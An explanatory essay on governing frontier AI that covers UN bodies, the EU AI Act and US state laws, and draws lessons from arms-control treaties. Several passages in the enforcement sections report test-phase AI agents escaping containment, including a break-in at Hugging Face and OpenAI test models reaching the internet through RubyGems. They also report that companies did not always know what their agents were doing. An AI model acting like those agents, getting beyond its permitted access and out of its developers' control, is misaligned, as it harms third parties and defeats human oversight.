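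Britain can use its testing expertise more effectively by offering it to developers than by threatening to withhold it. A developer may want a skilled government team to find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. If Britain withheld its testers, it would mainly deprive itself of information.

"Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development" (Paris Peace Forum, 2025), by Bengio and researchers at institutions in five countries, proposes a more ambitious strategy in which countries would pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. It argues that so few companies and countries now control advanced AI that everyone else's sovereignty, competitiveness and security are at risk. A joint project might also train people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them. But if it succeeded, it would add another competitor to the race, and it would help safety only if its members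 were more willing to hold back than the companies they were trying to match.

Recent behaviour gives some reason for doubt. In the autumn, Canada decided to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, another signatory of the Call. On 2 December, three weeks after the Paris meeting, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, gathered eight European companies, including ASML and Mistral, to speed up AI development in Europe. "We are convinced that we can win this race," Macron said afterwards. A government that wants its own company to catch up will hesitate to support limits that might stop that company. The leaders may see no contradiction, since a country can both build AI and test it carefully.

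Britain can also use its turn as chair of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Burnham wants the members to agree on an AI compact in 2027, based on principles that include human control and independent verification of how companies develop AI. Such verification would go considerably further than the Paris text. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long.

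### What the United Nations has set up

UN bodies have discussed AI since 2013, when a human rights expert raised autonomous weapons. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the Global Dispatches podcast that many Western governments first treated AI as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to talk about economic development and access. During the compact negotiations, she said, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. She now sees more agreement that the UN needs to discuss safety and risk.

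In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two new bodies through a resolution adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarize existing research in an annual report. The report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and the panel does not cover military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments and others discuss such findings.

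The agreement had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The United States also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report that month, so its objection is apparently not only to the UN.

The panel can still be useful without American support. Its warning about the Hugging Face attack gave governments a common description of the incident from scientists who do not work for OpenAI. But it cannot demand a company's records or order a test, so it relies on what developers, evaluators and governments disclose.

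The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026, and the next will take place in May 2027. Countries without a frontier developer can use these sessions to raise harms they have suffered from other countries' models and to agree on language that later appears in national law. However, the Dialogue cannot make rules for developers or require the United States or China to answer questions.

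Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Altman told the Council that if AI is to be democratic, labs in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone. The signatories of the Paris Call cite this meeting as one of the foundations of their work. The Council is the only UN body that can impose legal duties on states without their individual consent. It could act quickly if the United States and China both wanted a limit on AI, but either can veto a resolution.

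Three days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He would start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's communications agency, for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. They argue that countries that use AI in public services and infrastructure should have a say in rules for the companies that build it.

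Some of the technical work is already under way. In July, the ITU launched a group on trust and identity for AI agents, backed by 54 governments. Its security committee increased its work on agents from eight items to 25 in a year. This work includes auditable records and ways to suspend an agent. Developing countries are well represented. At the committee's June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or receive aid through it. A standard for recording an agent's actions would help investigators after an accident, but companies do not have to adopt it unless a government or customer requires it.

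The General Assembly's informal plenary on responsible AI, due on 15 December, is meant to build political support before the May session. It could encourage governments to start negotiating a convention, and the Assembly could later open those negotiations by a majority vote, even if the United States opposed them. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Governments would also have to decide whether tests done in one country would be accepted in another, and whether an international body or each member would enforce the rules.

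## Laws that already bind frontier developers in Europe and the US states

The European Union's AI Act already binds American and Chinese developers that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. California also has a law on frontier models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, for example by selling access online. Every such developer must prepare certain documents, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model.

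By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about a third of the threshold. A developer that is short of chips and trains efficiently may therefore avoid the presumption, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

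The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Arab48 notes that these duties still apply when a model is published under an open licence.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025).

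### What a breach can cost

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models itself, restrict access to them, fine their developers, and ask developers to withdraw or recall them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion in the previous year could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies when turnover is below €500 million. For example, 3 percent of a start-up's €100 million turnover is only €3 million, so it could be fined up to €15 million.

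The larger company would earn €600 million in about 11 days. If it expected a delayed launch to cost more than that, it might risk the fine. Losing access to the market would hurt it more, since a year's exclusion could cost it €4 billion if Europe provided a fifth of its sales. The Commission has something like the power of the ports that could detain an oil tanker. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord gave nobody such power.

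Any fine would take time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Some of the procedural rules were still in draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a total of ten years.

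### Who signed the code of practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that don't "need to demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

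| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

The first two rows follow the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which includes no major Chinese developer. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the main companies that did not join.

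The safety chapter matters most for limits on development. Its signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles the Seoul promise to stop, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened in their own policies. Each company still defines what is acceptable, but it must explain its criteria to a regulator that can ask for evidence. A company that ignores the code must show that it has met its legal duties in some other way.

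Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected companies that signed the code to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Meta and the Chinese companies gave up these advantages by not signing, but the Act still applies to them.

### The first months of enforcement

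The AI Office sent its first formal questions in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he is more likely to have seen the letters.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that roughly 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and roughly 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, what outside testing they allow, and how they monitor models after release.

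The summer's incidents were a harder case for the Office. Its officials judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen admitted that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

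The duty to report has worked unevenly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an incident in May. In that incident, models OpenAI was testing got onto the internet through RubyGems, a platform for programmers. OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information.

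The omission may have been legal, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was serious enough to require a report but that future ones may not be. That uncertainty makes it easier for a company to keep quiet about minor escapes.

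The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined a developer under these rules.

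So far, the law has more clearly changed what companies tell a regulator than what they build. The EU says its rules have already forced companies to hand over information, but it gives no details. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers the AI Office's staff of about 125 far too small. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself.

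### Does the Act cover tests and internal use?

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that stage. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

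The Commission disagrees. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until the developer retires the model.

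The Commission's reading is strongest for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. The Act requires the developer to assess risks that come from the model's development, which would be hard to do if everything before the release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the break-ins showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and so is difficult to apply to a model that nobody has put on the market.

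The Act's introductory text exempts some models that a company uses only for its own processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that already has such a model on the European market therefore cannot avoid its duties by calling some of the use internal.

A model that never enters the EU market may fall outside the Act, because the duties generally apply once a model is on the market (*Recital 97*, ai-act-law.eu). Apollo Research argues that the research exemption ends when a company starts using a model internally, but acknowledges some uncertainty. Even on that reading, a model that staff in California use on American servers would have little connection with Europe. The Act does not cap the compute of a training run, in Europe or elsewhere, or require a developer to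 get permission to start one.

### Ways around the law

The simplest alternative to complying is to stay out of the market. In 2024 Meta kept a model that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A developer can also launch in Europe later than elsewhere, or sell a weaker model there while its own researchers use the best one. If powerful models become most valuable for building even better ones, developers will lose less revenue by keeping them in-house.

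Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer under investigation could also claim to have fixed the problem, or shut down the model and switch to another. He wants regulators to specify remedies in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problems.

The European Commission has less leverage over a developer in Hangzhou with no office or income in Europe. It could fine the company but might struggle to collect. It could also order the company to withdraw an open-weight model, but that would not remove copies already downloaded. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has more to lose than a laboratory that only publishes its models.

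American developers can also turn to their own government. Bertuzzi reports that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Vance warned in Paris that Washington would not accept such pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic are still bound by the Act, but the Commission may hesitate to open a case if it expects the US to respond with tariffs.

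Washington can obstruct inspection more directly. The New Indian Express reports that after American export control orders, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a model. But if Washington forbids that access, an American developer has to break either American or European law, and it will probably break the European one.

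Despite these gaps, most leading American developers have chosen to comply, at least formally. Europe is too large a market to abandon lightly, and tests and documents cost little compared with training a model. Developers would have more reason to leave if European rules required them to stop training.

### The treaty that already exists

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty, for signature. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under Biden, signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

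The convention binds only states that ratify it, so signing is not enough. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Trump administration's rejection of global governance makes American ratification unlikely.

Even a government that ratified the convention would have a lot of freedom in how it applied it. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. Its rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including most frontier developers in most of their work, each state may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Governments report their measures to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines.

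The convention deals with testing more directly than the AI Act. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent broke into a hospital's records might well meet that condition. But a victim would still need a national law that applied to the developer. The convention is thus more legally binding than the Seoul commitments but requires less of a frontier company, as one would expect from Abbott and Snidal's distinction between the dimensions of legalization.

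### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, far less than the maximum in Europe.

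The duty to follow the framework gives a company's own promises some legal force. But the company still writes those promises and can openly change them, as it can under the Seoul commitments. The law requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California goes further than Europe in regulating how developers use their models internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from this use. The summaries may alert officials to a dangerous project that never becomes a product, but the requirement does not stop it.

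The law covers escaped agents less well. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

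California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and so is a group of attorneys general from Republican-led states, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, which cites Politico. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed legislation that creates a basis for independent safety checks of AI.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

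Neither state limits how capable a model may be. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it. The state now asks developers to disclose their risks but lets them decide which to take.

### What federal pre-emption would undo

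Congress can pass a law that overrides state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. In his December 2025 order on a national AI framework, Trump asked for such a law and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules.

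The usual argument for pre-emption, that a company should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules, makes sense for a start-up that sells an AI hiring tool across the country. Like Vance's case against regulation, it is much weaker against rules that cover only a few large developers, especially since New York has largely copied California's.

The effect would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal statute with mandatory testing and reporting to a national agency could be stronger than either state law and easier to enforce. Pre-emption without a replacement would end the legal duties to publish frameworks, report incidents and summarize internal risks. American developers would then have only voluntary arrangements for frontier safety at home, namely testing under the June order and the White House accord.

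The midterm elections have made a simple repeal of state rules less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Democrats could demand federal safety duties in exchange for pre-emption, but Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict. If neither side compromises, California's law will stay in force and the states will remain the main US source of binding duties for frontier developers.

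## Arms treaties between rivals: biological weapons, missiles and autonomous weapons

The United States and China cannot fine each other the way the European Union can fine a developer that wants to sell in Europe, so limits that cover both countries' developers would require the two rivals to agree. The best record of how rivals reach such agreements comes from arms control.

Arms treaties between rivals have had widely varying results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until the Soviet state collapsed. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. Four factors help to explain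 the differences: whether others could detect a breach, whether the banned technology had civilian value, how evenly matched the parties were, and what a party stood to lose by leaving.

### A ban that nobody inspected

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germ weapons were unreliable in battle and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. Washington therefore gave up little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

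Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose, which an outsider cannot determine from the equipment alone, because a vaccine maker and a weapons maker can grow the same bacterium in the same fermenter. The Soviet Union had rejected on-site inspection, so Britain and the United States accepted a treaty without it. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

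The Soviet Union expanded its programme at about the time the convention took effect in 1975. It put much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of pharmaceutical and research institutes, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a cover for secret American work. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway, but without inspections, even an official who preferred mutual restraint had no good evidence that the Americans had stopped.

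An accident exposed part of the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it from outside the country. Meselson and colleagues did not get access until 13 years later, after the Soviet collapse. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, their 1994 paper, mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, and livestock had died further along the same line, which established that the anthrax had come from the plant.

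Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare relevant sites, accept visits to randomly chosen ones and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and might expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection was reasonable, since technicians can clean a fermenter before visitors arrive. But even imperfect inspections would have forced the Soviet programme to keep dozens of sites, and the accounts of tens of thousands of employees, consistent with a false declaration.

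The negotiations ended there, and members have not agreed on a verification system since. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That would be a notable change from the American position of 2001 if other governments accepted it.

A member can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice. The Soviet Union had no reason to leave, because by staying it could cheat while the United States kept to the ban.

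### Missiles that both sides could count

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The agreement was deep by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because many of the missiles were new and neither army had planned to scrap them. But each side could keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, which made the agreement less deep than if they had destroyed those too. The missiles had no civilian use, so nobody outside the armed forces and their suppliers lost anything.

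The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took eight years to reach. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe and to offer talks about limiting them. Formal negotiations began in November 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of intermediate-range missiles and the United States had none in Europe. President Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles, but Moscow refused. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. Talks resumed in 1985, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987.

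Supporters of NATO's decision say the deployments gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that the American lead in AI keeps China talking follows the same logic. The history only partly supports it. The same deployments had driven the Soviet delegation out of the talks in 1983, and Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, badly wanted to cut military spending. Building something to bargain with is also riskier for AI. A missile built for that purpose could stay in its shelter until both sides were ready to destroy it. If the danger is losing control of a very capable model, a country that trains one to gain leverage creates the danger it wants to negotiate about.

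Verification combined several methods:

1. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, with photographs and dimensions.
2. Inspectors visited the sites to check the list.
3. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles.
4. They could return to the listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for another five.
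5. Up to 30 inspectors could live beside one factory in each country and check what came out of its gate.

The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. This was the one case in which a banned missile could pass for a legal one, so the negotiators wrote rules specifically for it. American inspectors could measure the containers leaving the plant and X-ray their contents. For the first few years, the Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of SS-25 garages on request so that American satellites could photograph the launchers.

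The total ban made cheating easier to spot because any missile seen after the deadline was a breach, whereas under a cap of, say, 500 missiles, an analyst who saw one would still have had to count the others. Visits alone could not have guaranteed that cheating would be found. If a country had 100 listed sites and inspectors chose 20 different ones at random each year, their chance of reaching a particular site within three years would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, and a sensible cheat would hide the missile at an unlisted site anyway. But the lists and visits made it risky to cheat at listed sites, so satellites and spies could concentrate on the rest.

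The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher over a long distance, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaching the treaty too.

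The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the treaty had banned. Leaving had become easier because NATO allies accepted the American evidence and the United States now wanted such missiles in Asia. China had never joined the treaty, and Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that the ban would have covered about 95 percent of China's missile force. A US–China limit on AI would come under similar strain if developers in a third country approached the frontier.

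### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A remotely operated drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision does not qualify, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

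The convention has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that agreements therefore tend to go only as far as the least willing members will accept. Members did agree to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but those had little military value. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, members have adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. The protocol they added in 2003 mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

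The talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021) reported that in December 2021 members only let their expert group continue without a concrete goal. In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus, according to a United Nations report (2025). The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

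Members reached that consensus by weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement was one of the few specific enough for a soldier to know whether he had met it.

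### What the three powers wanted in November

The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. Many states were pressing for a treaty. In 2025 the UN General Assembly had asked the convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026 one of its committees approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the backing of 163 states. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 members of the convention that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the coalition's director said that only about a dozen states opposed binding rules.

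The United States was one of them. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. It argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that governments can update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. Vesti, a Bulgarian news site relaying Newsweek's account, reports that the United States also claimed autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. That may be true of a well-tested system with a narrow target, such as an incoming missile, but it isn't a reason to keep a weapon legal when nobody can predict or control it.

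Russia was more obstructive. Its delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On the first day in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had not negotiated in good faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

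Antena 3 reports that China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. China was vaguer in its September statement, backing "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to all. It has also defined autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban with that definition would barely restrict China's army.

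Reports conflict on Europe's position. The Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, while the American broadcaster NPR named France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France's statement in September falls between the two. The French delegate said the new mandate could be a mandate to negotiate, but that France would work with others on any version that won consensus.

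The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with members agreeing to "develop" or "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. They avoided the word "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to it, conference president Julien Thöni told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group can recommend whether the instrument should be binding. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but still would not accept a binding treaty.

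UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Her optimism has some basis, because each mandate since 2021 has been more specific than the last. But the same states can block the next decision, and by then they will have two more years of experience with the weapons.

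### Why autonomous weapons are hard to ban

A breach of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be very hard to detect. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. Such a drone is not fully autonomous if a pilot chose the target, but a software change could let it choose for itself, and the wreckage might look identical. Experts cited by the news agency DPA found no evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons, while activists say that a few already have. Public information is often not enough to settle who is right.

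The cameras, small motors and image-recognition software in autonomous weapons are also used in ordinary civilian products. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some of these weapons. The parties that have invested most heavily in the technology would give up more than the others. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, and a state can withdraw from the whole convention on a year's notice.

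Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that states can agree on such a treaty in 15 months. Without the consensus rule, Russia could not stop them, but it would not have to join. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban among countries that make no autonomous weapons would be of little use. The landmine treaty did reduce the use of mines well beyond its members. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave it. They were no longer willing to forgo mines while Russia, a hostile neighbour that had never joined the treaty, was fighting a war nearby.

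The United States and the Soviet Union took a different approach in 1971, when they presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention and other governments then joined the negotiation. Two states can agree more easily than 128, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the important frontier AI developers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Could others see a breach? | Civilian value | Were the parties near parity? | Cost of leaving |
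|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Hardly | High for the germs and equipment, none for the weapons | Roughly, in nuclear arms | Three months' notice, but cheating in secret was cheaper |
| Medium-range missiles | Mostly, while inspections lasted | None | Roughly, once both had deployed missiles | Six months' notice, and new missiles on the other side |
| Autonomous weapons | Rarely | High for the parts | No | No specific treaty exists |
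| A limit on training frontier models | Perhaps, for the largest training runs | Very high | By most public estimates, the US leads by months | The other side would resume training too |

Scholars draw lessons for AI from arms control, usually without claiming that AI models are like missiles. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, argues from nuclear history that norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organized groups of experts can get governments to start negotiating. He also warns that complex military AI systems will have accidents even when a human is nominally in control. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think states are unlikely to ban military AI as a whole but might agree to restrict particular uses.

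Others consider the comparison with arms treaties misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) compares it to electricity or the combustion engine. A treaty banning engines would be impossible to negotiate. This is a strong argument against a ban on AI but a weaker one against a limit on the largest training runs, because the INF Treaty banned certain missiles without banning rockets.

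In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether a technology's civilian uses obstruct agreement depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish them from military uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need extensive access, and if the technology is also widespread, that access reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. Missiles were distinctive and kept separate from civilian life, so agreement was comparatively easy. AI seems to have both problems. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that serves a bank, and an inspector who could examine every computation might learn enough to copy the model.

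Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Soviet and then Russian inspectors spent 13 years monitoring a factory in Magna, Utah, which a private company, Hercules, owned when the monitoring began. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further by sending inspectors to ordinary chemical plants that have never made weapons. American chemical manufacturers supported that treaty, but the drug industry resisted visits under the biological protocol. The main difference between Hercules and an AI developer is commercial. Hercules was a defence contractor whose missile work depended on the government, while OpenAI or Alibaba could lose customers around the world if an inspector leaked its methods.

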